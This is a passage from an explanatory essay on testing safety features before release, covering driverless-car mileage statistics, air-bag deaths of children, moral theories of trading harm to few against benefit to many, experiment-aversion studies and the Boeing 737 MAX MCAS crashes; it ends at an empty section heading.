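H is the human death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and λ is the rate for the driverless cars, assumed to be 20 percent lower. The 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the test is for a difference in one direction only. If the cars were only 5 percent safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles, which would take nearly 10,000 years.

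A fleet of 10,000 cars would take about five years to drive the 11 billion miles, but putting that many driverless cars on public roads is hard to distinguish from releasing them. Other assumptions make the figures too low. Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, though it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. A regulator could set an easier test, requiring only that the cars be no more than slightly worse than human drivers. This would take fewer miles if the cars were in fact better.

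Driverless taxis have since driven nearly the shortest of these distances for deaths, but with paying passengers aboard. Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Even with no deaths, that would be slightly too few miles to show with 95 percent confidence that the cars are no deadlier than the average American driver of 2013. That average is also a poor comparison because it covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country, while the taxis operate in a few cities.

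For more frequent events, the evidence is much stronger. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which needed only about 50 million miles of driving, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Detecting differences this large takes far fewer miles than detecting a 20 percent difference.

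A car that seldom injures anyone probably seldom kills anyone either, because many of the same mistakes lead to both. But this inference could fail if the software had a rare fault that was nearly always fatal. Also, miles driven with an old version of the software are good evidence about a new version only if the update has not introduced new dangers.

### Testing the dangerous situation itself

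If we could find rare harms only by waiting for them to occur, pre-deployment evaluation would often be pointless. In the previous section's worked example, testing for more than about two years and three months did worse than releasing the feature without testing, and most of the periods in the table are longer than that.

But many harms are rare only because the situation that leads to them is rare. The original air bags had to inflate fast enough to cushion a large adult without a seat belt, so some of them hit anyone within the first two or three inches of their path with great force. A child could get that close by sliding forward as the driver braked, and a baby in a rear-facing seat was always close. The deaths were so rare per vehicle-year because very few cars have a child in that position when they crash.

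An engineer can create the situation on purpose. Suppose the bag delivers a fatal blow in half of the cases where a child is that close. Five tests with a child-sized dummy then have a 97 percent chance of showing at least one fatal blow, since 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97. Doing so raises p from about one in a million to one in two, so the engineer needs five tests instead of 3.4 million vehicle-years.

Tests of this kind are less good at predicting how many people a feature will harm, because that also depends on how often the situation arises. Before manufacturers weakened their air bags in the late 1990s, NHTSA tested weaker bags on dummies placed close to them and predicted 44 percent fewer air-bag deaths among children aged 1 to 12. Kahane later compared cars with the older and newer bags on the road between 1998 and 2003. The rate of air-bag deaths among children up to 12, including babies, was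 83 percent lower in cars with the newer bags. NHTSA correctly predicted that weaker bags would save children, but its estimate was about half the actual effect. The road comparison used data from 457 million vehicle-years and included 90 child deaths.

Testing for a harm in a particular situation also requires somebody to think of that situation first. Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road miles with simulations, tests of particular traffic scenarios and pilot studies, but they expect some uncertainty about the safety of driverless cars to remain when the cars go on sale. They therefore want regulators to plan from the start to revise the rules as evidence comes in.

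If a drug causes a fatal reaction in 1 patient in 50,000 and nobody knows what those patients have in common, testers can't pick patients or conditions that make the reaction more likely to appear. By the rule of three, they would need to test about 150,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

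## Whether benefit to many justifies harm to a few

Even a perfect test would measure only how many people a safety feature saves and how many it harms. A surgeon weighs risks and benefits for one patient, but a safety feature often helps one person and hurts another. For example, the 65 children in Kahane's count of air-bag deaths would have survived their crashes without the air bags. A parent who asks why one of them had to die may not be satisfied to hear that air bags saved a larger number of adults.

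### Adding up the lives

On the aggregate view, benefit to many can justify harm to a few, because every life counts equally and the right policy is the one that saves the most. A regulator who had banned air bags to protect about 290 people would have let some 27,000 others die.

Adding up harms is harder to defend when the harms differ in size. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, compares saving Ann from a terminal illness with sparing other people a mild headache. If harms simply add up, we should let Ann die to prevent enough headaches, which many people find plainly wrong. A compromise called partial aggregation, as Francis (2024) defines it in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, holds that a large number of somewhat smaller harms can outweigh a serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. Air bags prevent some deaths and cause others, so Ann's case has little bearing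 on them. It is more relevant to a machine guard that prevents thousands of bruises but occasionally kills an operator.

A count of lives saved and lost can also easily leave out alternative designs. Air bags did much more good than harm compared with no air bags, but manufacturers could have made weaker ones, and when they did, far fewer children died. A large net benefit does not excuse a manufacturer for deaths that an inexpensive design change would have prevented. Manufacturers find such changes through testing, so even someone who cares only about the total number of lives saved has a reason to test a feature that obviously saves lives.

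### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

Most American states prohibit drowning someone but don't require a stranger to rescue a drowning swimmer. Many philosophers likewise think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If they are right, a regulator can't judge a safety feature just by subtracting the deaths it causes from the deaths it prevents. A company whose air bag kills a child has caused that death, while a company that never sells air bags has only failed to protect people from the ordinary dangers of the road.

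The distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them is more plausible as a reason to give extra weight to the deaths one causes than as a rule against ever causing one. Ambulances sometimes hit pedestrians, and hardly anyone would ban them. Air bags saved about 93 people for each person they killed, so they are justified unless causing one death is as bad as failing to prevent 93. The imaginary feature from the first section, which prevents 100 deaths and causes 10, is not justified if causing a death is more than 10 times as bad as failing to prevent one. The distinction therefore matters most for features that save only a few times as many people as they kill.

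The distinction between causing harm and allowing it is harder to apply to regulators. A regulator who approves an air bag doesn't make or install it. One who bans it stops a company from protecting its customers, which is more like holding back a lifeguard than watching a swimmer drown. The distinction does fit companies and public bodies that install features themselves, as Texas did with its highway signs.

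### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is right only if we could justify it to each person. It does not add up benefits and harms across people. To choose between two policies, a contractualist finds the strongest complaint any individual would have against each, and picks the policy whose strongest complaint is weaker. One person's complaint about dying is stronger than anyone's complaint about a headache, so a contractualist would save that person's life rather than prevent any number of headaches.

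It is less clear how strong a complaint is when nobody knows who will suffer the harm. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, addresses this with a case that Rüger also discusses. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines. Suppose a healthy life has a value of 10, life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0.

| Vaccine | What happens | Expected value for each child |
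|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | 8 |
| 2 | Every child has a 99.9 percent chance of full protection and a 0.1 percent chance of death | 9.99 |
| 3 | 999,000 children are fully protected, and 1,000 children whose names we know die | 10 or 0 |

Some contractualists judge complaints by how things turn out (*ex post*). Among a million children, vaccine 2 will almost certainly fail at least one, and that child's complaint will be stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg, so these contractualists choose vaccine 1. Frick judges complaints by each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) and chooses vaccine 2. If we cared only about Ann, we would give her vaccine 2, because 9.99 is more than 8. The same is true of every other child. If Ann then dies, we can still truthfully say that we did what was best for her given what we knew. We could not say this to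 the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 is certain to fail. Scanlon originally judged complaints by outcomes but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's paper.

Frick's approach explains why deaths concentrated in a subgroup seem worse than the same number spread at random. The imaginary feature in the first section lowers each adult's risk of death by 1 in 9,500 and raises each child's by 1 in 5,000. The children have the stronger complaint, so on Frick's approach nobody should release the feature to everyone, even though it saves a net 90 lives. If the 100 deaths it prevents and the 10 it causes were spread at random over all users, everyone's prospects would improve and releasing it would be acceptable.

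But the approach can allow many more deaths than it prevents. Suppose the feature reached 95 million adults, with the same benefit for each, and still only 50,000 children. It would save 10,000 adults and kill 10 children, and each child's complaint would still be stronger than each adult's. If the children could not be excluded, Frick's approach would require letting 10,000 people die to spare 10. A contractualist could avoid this by also giving some weight to totals, but would then have to say how many lives outweigh a stronger complaint, which is the kind of calculation the theory was supposed to do without.

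Judging by outcomes gives no answer when people die whether or not we release a feature, because the strongest complaints on the two sides are equal. Many people would then save the greater number, as Henning (2023) notes, but they need a further reason to do so. Judging by outcomes also forbids a feature that prevents only broken bones and kills one user in ten million, once enough people use it. The same reasoning would forbid most things that millions of people do.

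### Victims we can name

Rüger thinks Frick gives too much importance to whether we know who the victims are. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes us choose whether he fires at the one weak box or the 25 strong ones. Firing at the weak box would kill Zeta, who is inside. The strong boxes would stop the bullets but shatter, leaving the other hostages disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. Any contractualist would save Zeta.

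Then Rüger makes the boxes opaque, so that nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage can now expect a life worth 9.62 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. Frick's approach therefore implies that we should let the person in the weak box die. Rüger sees no reason why the opaque glass should matter. Frick's supporters can reply that the hostages, if asked, might all vote for the shot at the weak box. The two sides disagree about whether such a vote would adequately justify that choice to the person about to die.

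Testing can help identify the people a product would harm before it is released. Frick discusses a vaccine that will certainly fail some children, whom only a very expensive test could identify. He thinks we may give the vaccine without the test, because there are limits to what anyone can expect us to spend on finding out about each child. This implies that when a test is cheap, the maker cannot use its own ignorance as an excuse. A few crashes with a child-sized dummy would have shown which passengers the original air bags endangered. Frick's justification is much stronger for a drug that kills 1 patient in 50,000 for no known reason, because no affordable test would identify the victims beforehand.

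Philosophers have had a similar argument about HIV. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler considered whether to spend a limited budget on treating infected patients or on preventing new infections, which might save more people. They held that all lives have equal worth, so there is no sound moral reason to favour people we can identify. Frick disputes this in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) looks at the related conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He finds that Frick's kind of contractualism matches most people's intuitions in many such cases, but possibly not all.

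### Warnings, opt-outs and off-switches

Consent can partly solve the problem. If someone knows that a feature might injure them and chooses to use it anyway, they have much less to complain about than a person who had no say. A maker can give users a say by warning them, letting them opt out, or adding an off-switch.

An off-switch can make a feature fairer without saving more lives. Suppose the feature that prevents 100 adult deaths and causes 10 child deaths comes with a switch. Parents turn it off for 80 percent of the children, so 2 children die instead of 10. But 10 percent of adults also turn it off, perhaps because it annoys them, and 10 of them die as a result. The net number of lives saved falls from 90 to 88. A regulator who looked only at the total would leave the switch out, but someone who wanted to justify the feature to each person would probably include it, because the 10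 adults who died had a choice.

Children usually have no such choice. An air-bag switch protects a child only if an adult knows about the danger and remembers to turn the air bag off. A warning label doesn't help a toddler, and it does little for an adult who has to act within seconds, like the employee in the vault who pulled the fire alarm. Consent also means little when refusing requires too great a sacrifice, as it does for a student who would have to leave school to avoid its gun-detection cameras.

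Bystanders may not know there is anything to refuse. A driver can try to ignore a highway sign but cannot stop the driver behind from reading it. Texas could not have asked everyone for permission, because a single refusal would have kept the sign blank for thousands of others. Researchers face the same difficulty when they study whole communities. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* describes a 1920s experiment in Chicago in which an investigator sent voting information to randomly chosen districts. Political scientists have generally run such experiments without asking the people involved.

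Where consent is impossible, the people who benefit could at least compensate those who are hurt. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers everyday activities that put some people at greater risk than others. Frick's argument about Ann does not cover these activities, because it assumes that everyone faces the same gamble. Compensation might make such an activity acceptable to the people who bear most of the risk. But money is a poor remedy for the death of a child, and it can only be paid if the victims can be identified. Nobody can tell which crashes in Texas happened because of a sign, so the state would not know whom to pay.

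### Whether an untested release is an experiment

A drug company spends years on trials with volunteers, but a phone company can sell a new device to a billion people without any trials, even though nobody knows how it will affect them. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, thinks we should treat the introduction of such a technology as an experiment on society. Governments usually try to predict a technology's effects and regulate accordingly, but van de Poel points out in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) that prediction cannot deal with effects nobody has thought of. He therefore judges new technologies by the principles doctors follow in research on patients, which are to avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be fair.

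The states' use of highway signs fell well short of these standards, and a medical study run the same way would not be approved. The states did not ask drivers for consent, kept no planned comparison group and, as far as Hall and Madsen could find, made no attempt to measure the effect.

The same thing happens on a small scale in schools. *Terracotta*, a paper about software for classroom research, notes that a teacher who tries a new method is running an uncontrolled experiment. The students run the same risk of getting a worse lesson as they would in a proper trial, but the teacher learns less. The class may do well because its students are strong, and the teacher is judging a method they invented themselves.

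A defender of untested release can reply that intentions matter. A state that puts up a sign is trying to help every driver who sees it, while a researcher deliberately treats some people differently in order to learn something. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists six objections to such trials that the political scientist Stéphane Baele collected in 2013. Two support this reply: researchers treat equal people unequally, and they use people as a means to an end. But three others (unforeseen harm, lack of consent, and the question of who answers for the damage) apply just as well to an untested release.

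The objection about unequal treatment is weak when nobody knows which option is better, since the researcher is not knowingly giving anyone the worse one. The objection about using people is more serious, especially if the results will mainly benefit others. But drivers who pass a sign every day stand to gain from learning whether it causes crashes.

A second reply is that the principles of medical research are too demanding. If every new technology needed the consent of everyone it affected, nobody could put up a road sign. This is a good objection to requiring individual consent, but it doesn't apply to measuring the results, protecting the people most at risk, or stopping when something goes wrong. Van de Poel also doesn't require a maker to prove a feature safe before release, because he thinks some effects will appear only in use.

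### Do people prefer an untested policy to a trial?

If an untested release is an experiment without controls, people who accept it should also accept a randomised trial, which assigns people to options by chance. But in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found that many people object to such trials even when they object to neither option.

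In one scenario, a hospital director wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Some participants read that the director printed the precautions on the back of doctors' badges, and others read that the director put them on posters. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other. In some versions, the director planned to adopt whichever method saved more lives. Participants rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Average ratings were 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the trial.

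Meyer and colleagues then tried seven scenarios outside ordinary medical care. The table's last column shows the sum of the objections to the two policies.

| Scenario | Object to policy A | Object to policy B | Object to a trial of A against B | A and B added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 21.2% | 24.3% |
| Driverless cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
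| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% | 19.3% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 34.7% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 31.7% | 39.9% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 39.5% |

Participants rated the trial significantly lower than the policies in every scenario except basic income.

Participants' explanations were inconsistent. None of the scenarios mentioned consent, but in the four experiments where the researchers analysed comments, 18 percent of those who read about a trial complained that nobody had asked or told the people involved, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a policy. About a quarter of those who read about a trial objected to "playing with lives" or something similar, compared with one person out of 791 who read about a policy. Nearly 10 percent of all participants thought that experts already knew, or should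 know, what works. Education and scientific knowledge made almost no difference, and health professionals reacted like everyone else.

*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offered a simpler explanation. Suppose 30 percent of people cannot eat dairy and another 30 percent cannot eat peanuts. A dessert with one of these ingredients is unacceptable to 30 percent, but an experiment that randomly gives people one dessert or the other is unacceptable to 60 percent, even if nobody minds experiments. The table is consistent with this explanation. In six of the seven scenarios, fewer people objected to the trial than to the two policies added together, and in the poverty scenario the figures are almost equal.

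The sum is an upper limit, though, because some people dislike both policies. Dietvorst and his co-authors therefore asked 99 new participants to rate both, and used the correlation between the ratings to estimate the lower of the two ratings each original participant would have given. These estimates averaged 3.44, while ratings of the trials averaged 3.48. They concluded that people had objected to the policies and not to the experiment. They also criticised the hospital scenario because only the people who read about the trial learned that the director had two ways of saving lives and was withholding one of them from each patient. Meyer's team did not accept that their original analysis had a problem.

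The two sides could settle the statistical question by having the same people rate all three options. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) did this in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, with 1,955 participants and five scenarios. In four of the five, participants rated the trial lower, on average, than whichever policy they each liked less. Across all five, 24 percent of participants called the trial inappropriate while objecting to neither policy, which the dessert explanation can't account for.

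The exception was driverless cars, the scenario closest to safety features, where the trial scored 3.62 on average and the policy each person liked less scored 3.31. Across the five scenarios, 44 percent of people ranked the trial as the worst option and 37 percent ranked it as the best.

Later studies have not ended the argument. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reports one exact repetition and six variations, with 5,200 participants in total, and concludes that people show no general dislike of experiments. In reply, *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) points out that the exact repetition reproduced the original result. The variations changed many things at once, such as the number of hospitals and the number of questions about each, so it is hard to know why the dislike appeared on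 some measures but not others.

People's dislike of trials seems to depend on what is being tested. In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28 and 57 percent rated a trial comparing two policies below both policies, and between 6 and 35 percent rated it above both. People disliked trials of mask rules and safety checklists, but showed no significant dislike of trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines. The researchers had expected a difference like this, because nobody could think that doctors already knew how to treat a new disease. If that is the reason, people will object most to testing the features whose benefit seems obvious. Asking for consent may not help much, since Vogt and colleagues report that in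 other work many people still objected when the scenario included it.

These participants were all judging short descriptions of imaginary decisions, and the people who actually decide whether to run a trial may have other reasons to avoid one. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments in Policymaking*, Briscese and List showed policymakers the results of a real experiment in which a widely used programme did not work. The policymakers lowered their opinion of the programme, but they also became less interested in running experiments. Briscese and List planned a follow-up survey in May 2026 to find out whether policymakers who react this way dislike evaluation itself, doubt the particular study, or expect the public to be angry.

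## Two case histories: air bags and the Boeing 737 MAX

Surveys about imaginary policies reveal little about how engineers and officials handle real safety features, so this section examines air bags and MCAS, a piece of software in the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. Both have unusually detailed histories because they killed people. American investigators began examining air-bag deaths one by one in the early 1990s, and authorities in several countries investigated MCAS, which had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down before two fatal crashes. The makers tested both features at length before release, but not properly in the situations where they turned out to be dangerous.

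### Why the first air bags were so forceful

In 1984, the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to start fitting automatic protection, such as air bags or self-fastening seat belts. Only 12.5 percent of people in cars wore seat belts at the time, and the department particularly wanted to protect those who didn't, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, NHTSA's later proposal for weaker air bags.

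To certify a car with air bags, its maker had to crash it into a rigid barrier at 30 miles per hour with unbelted dummies the size of an average man in the front seats. As Kahane explains, people in such a crash stay in their seats for about the first 50 milliseconds while the front of the car crumples. The passenger compartment stops within another 50 to 75 milliseconds, while unbelted occupants keep moving forward at nearly 30 miles per hour. The bag has to be full before they leave their seats, so the system has less than 50 milliseconds to detect the crash, release the gas and inflate the bag.

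A seat belt absorbs part of a person's energy in a crash. If a grown man isn't wearing one, the air bag needs enough gas pressure to stop him before he hits the steering wheel or dashboard, and the pressure is much higher when the bag starts to open than when it is full. Small cars made this worse because they have less metal to crumple, so they stop more abruptly and the bag has to fill even sooner.

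The opening bag could hit babies in rear-facing seats, children who slid forward, and short drivers who sat close to the wheel to reach the pedals. First-generation bags killed 78 drivers between 1990 and 2003. Of these, 35 were women no taller than 5 feet 3 inches, and none was over 6 feet.

### Lives saved and lives lost

By the end of 2004, air bags had saved an estimated 16,905 drivers and adult or teenage passengers. By the end of 2005, NHTSA had recorded 264 people killed by air bags in crashes they would otherwise have survived: 166 children, 85 drivers and 13 adult passengers.

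Passenger air bags saved far fewer lives for each death they caused than driver air bags did. In November 1996, NHTSA estimated that driver air bags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19, while passenger air bags had saved 164 and killed 33, all but one of them children. NHTSA's *The Safety Problem*, an appendix from the same period, projects that if every car and light truck had both bags and nothing else changed, passenger bags would save 714 teenagers and adults and kill 128 children each year.

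These figures do not include children whom the bag may have saved. To measure the total effect on children, Kahane used the fact that many models had an air bag only for the driver for several years before they gained one for the passenger. He looked at frontal crashes that killed a child in the front seat, the driver, or both. In cars without a passenger bag, 270 children and 297 drivers died. In cars with an original passenger bag, the numbers were 348 and 261. Since the driver had an air bag in both cases, the number of driver deaths gives a rough allowance for how many severe crashes there were:

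change in a child's risk = (348 ÷ 261) ÷ (270 ÷ 297) − 1 = 0.47

The original passenger air bag raised a child's risk of dying in a frontal crash by 47 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 17 to 85 percent. The effect depended heavily on age.

| Age | Deaths in frontal crashes, 1990–2003 | Deaths the air bag caused | Share | Change in overall risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 42 | 27 | 64% | +208% |
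| 1–5 | 158 | 80 | 51% | +129% |
| 6–10 | 117 | 37 | 32% | +37% |
| 11–12 | 34 | 2 | 6% | −51% |
| All under 13 | 351 | 146 | 42% | +47% |

The increase for children aged 6 to 10 could be due to chance. Among those aged 11 and 12, air bags prevented many more deaths than they caused, so even "children" was too broad a description of who was at risk.

### Early warnings and the first deaths

At NHTSA's first public meeting on automatic restraints, in 1969, carmakers said air bags might kill people. In the 1970s, researchers used laboratory simulations to study the danger to children, and some manufacturers got good results from bags that could inflate at more than one level of force. In its analysis for the 1984 rule, the government accepted that air bags could put "a small number of children" at greater risk than the crash itself. It compared air bags to a drug that saves many lives but has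 limited side effects.

Officials knew about the danger but underestimated it. Analyses from the 1970s and 1980s suggested that the benefits of air bags would far exceed the harm for almost every group except infants. The 1984 analysis also relied on new child-restraint laws to keep children away from the bag. But as many as 35 percent of young children still rode unrestrained in 1995, according to the CDC bulletin *Air-Bag Associated Fatal Injuries to Infants and Children*.

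Officials may also have had a reason to discount the carmakers' warnings. National Academies' *Expanding Airbags amid Public Outcry* (2026) recounts that the industry resisted air bags for years, arguing that they were not worth the cost. A company that doesn't want to install a feature has an incentive to exaggerate its dangers, so a regulator needs its own test to check the company's claims. The required crash test could not do this because it used no child-sized dummy. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) criticises the test for also leaving out braking before impact and seats moved all the way forward. Manufacturers voluntarily tested with dummies of other sizes, but they could sell an air bag even if it was unsafe for a child-sized dummy.

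In 1991, before an air bag had killed any infant, NHTSA warned parents not to put rear-facing child seats in front of air bags. The warning did not cover older children. In 1993, the CDC advised that all children travel in the back but still allowed forward-facing child seats in front of an air bag under certain conditions.

NHTSA investigators confirmed their first air-bag death in 1991, although the agency's records include a driver who died in 1990. The first child killed by an air bag was an unrestrained 6-year-old in the front of a new car that hit a stopped vehicle in Ohio in April 1993. Five more children died in 1994, eight in 1995, and 18 in the first eleven months of 1996. Meanwhile, the number of new vehicles with passenger air bags grew from about 1.4 million in the 1993 model year to 10.8 million in the 1996 model year. Manufacturers had therefore put the bags in millions of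 vehicles before there were enough deaths to show how serious the problem was.

By late 1995, NHTSA knew of 30 people killed by air bags, 13 of them children. According to the National Academies, it had at first blamed such deaths on people not wearing restraints. This was largely right for school-age children, since Kahane found that air bags increased the risk almost not at all for belted children aged 6 to 10. But air bags nearly doubled the risk for children aged 1 to 5 even when they were in a safety seat or belt, though some of these restraints were probably misused. The explanation was wrong for infants, since 24 of the 27 killed by first-generation air bags were in safety seats.

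Warnings had not been enough either. In July 1995, an air bag killed a 20-day-old baby in Pennsylvania in a car travelling at about 23 miles per hour. The sun visor and the child seat each had a warning label.

In October 1995, NHTSA began a campaign to move children to the back seat. It proposed new labels saying that an air bag might kill unbelted children and infants in rear-facing seats, but parents who had lost children wanted a blunter warning against putting any child in front. The agency worried that this would frighten people away from air bags altogether, but it eventually agreed to stronger wording.

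The campaign as a whole seems to have worked. According to NHTSA, the share of parents who thought a child of 8 or younger could safely ride in front of an air bag fell from 78 percent in 1996 to 18 percent in 2002. In the three states it examined, the proportion of infants and toddlers in crashes who were riding in front fell from 26 percent in 1995 to 8 percent in 2001.

### Weaker bags: the forecast and the outcome

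The obvious remedy was to use less gas, but Ford told NHTSA in 1995 that such bags would probably fail the required test with unbelted dummies. Data from an Australian car, the Holden Commodore, suggested that a gentler bag could work well. Holden had designed the bag for people who wore seat belts, and adding it to a belt reduced moderate and serious injuries to drivers by 39 percent, compared with 22 percent for American bags. The Australian data were limited, however, and Americans were less likely to wear belts.

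Between April and August 1996, NHTSA ran 89 tests with original and weakened bags. It used dummies representing children, a small woman and an average man, and placed some of them right against the dashboard or wheel. It forecast 44 percent fewer air-bag deaths among children aged 1 to 12, based on the forces on the child dummies' necks and the assumption that manufacturers would reduce the bags' power by 20 to 35 percent. It made no estimate for infants because it had not tested weakened bags with infant dummies.

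The agency also expected weaker bags to protect unbelted adults less well, because an adult might push through a softer bag and hit the steering wheel or dashboard. In its January 1997 proposal, it estimated that one version of the new rule would save at most 83 forward-facing children a year, but that between 336 and 986 unbelted adults whom the old bags would have saved might die each year. Carmakers predicted the loss of no more than eight large adults a year. NHTSA thought the net effect could still be positive, partly because manufacturers could adjust weaker bags to protect belted people better.

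NHTSA wanted to go ahead even if the change caused more deaths than it prevented. It thought a safety device should not kill a significant number of people in crashes that would not otherwise have seriously hurt them. It also pointed out that adults could protect themselves by fastening their belts, while young children depended on others. NHTSA was using the moral arguments about causing deaths and about consent to choose a rule. Under its worst-case estimate, it was willing to accept the deaths of about 12 unbelted adults for each child saved, at least until manufacturers could develop air bags that adjusted to the person in the seat.

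In March 1997, the agency let manufacturers replace the barrier crash test with a sled test, which slows the dummies less abruptly. By the start of the 1999 model year, manufacturers were certifying about 99 percent of new vehicles this way.

The child death rate actually fell 83 percent, from 353 per billion vehicle-years with the older air bags to 62 with the newer ones. Kahane compared the two over the same years so that children's move to the back seat would not distort the result. The forecast left out infants, but this does not explain the gap between the 44 percent it predicted and the actual 83 percent. The rate fell 78 percent for children up to 5, excluding babies in rear-facing seats, and 82 percent for those aged 6 to 10.

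The forecast was probably too low because manufacturers did more than reduce the propellant. The bags' peak pressure fell by only 13 percent on average, less than NHTSA had planned, but some manufacturers also moved the bags farther from occupants, made them smaller, or changed how they inflated. NHTSA had mostly tested existing bags with less propellant, not the designs carmakers sold.

The new bags also eliminated the overall harm to children. In frontal crashes with the new bags, 0.74 children died for every driver who died, compared with 1.33 with the original bags and 0.91 with no passenger bag.

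The feared increase in adult deaths did not appear. Drivers had the same risk of death in frontal crashes with either kind of bag, with a confidence interval from a 5 percent fall to a 4 percent rise. Adult and teenage passengers had a 5 percent lower risk with the new bags, a difference that could be due to chance. By the time it issued the final rule, NHTSA had reduced its forecast to a rise of 0.3 to 2.8 percent for correctly seated adults, which is too small for these data to rule out. The worst forecast, 16 percent more deaths among unbelted passengers, looks unlikely because their death rate fell by 7 percent.

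If the original bags had been as gentle as the new ones, about 120 of the 146 children in the table would have lived. Air bags saved thousands of people, so preventing those deaths would not have justified keeping all air bags off the market for years. But NHTSA's tests took only five months, and carmakers and regulators, who had known about the danger since 1969, could have done similar tests without delaying air bags.

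### What MCAS was for

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose was at a steep angle to the oncoming air (a high angle of attack), the engine housings produced extra lift. This made the control column feel lighter than regulations allowed, so a pilot might more easily pull the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. If the angle of attack became too high during manual flight with the flaps up, the software tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

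The first version of MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It required both a high angle of attack and a strong acceleration, and could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests revealed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the acceleration requirement. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, the software pushed the nose down in level flight. When the pilot corrected this, the software waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

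### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Engineers classify possible aircraft failures by their worst likely effect. The design must ensure that no single fault can cause a "catastrophic" failure. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic. That rating, which turned out to be wrong, made it easier to accept a design that depended on one sensor.

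The rating was based on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. In September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that federal guidelines allowed Boeing to assume a response within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, about this result.

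Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator while assessing the hazard. But in September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that these tests had reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, not the false sensor reading that would cause it. In a real cockpit, the false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about speed and altitude, so pilots had to work out what was wrong while several alarms were going at once. Indonesian investigators added that the tests had never let MCAS move the stabiliser by the full 2.5 degrees.

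### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS, which was not described in the pilots' manual, pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The airline did not fix the fault, and the next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft as Flight 610. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

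Just over a week later, Boeing and the FAA told airlines about the danger and reminded pilots how to switch off power to the stabiliser. In December, the FAA estimated that without a permanent fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 soon after take-off. The crew switched off power to the stabiliser motor, as the new instructions said, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel that moves the stabiliser by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The plane crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX over the next few days, and the FAA followed on March 13.

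Monitoring a feature after release works only if somebody acts on the harm they notice. Boeing and the FAA noticed the problem with MCAS within days of the first crash but left it in service for another four months.

### What certification missed

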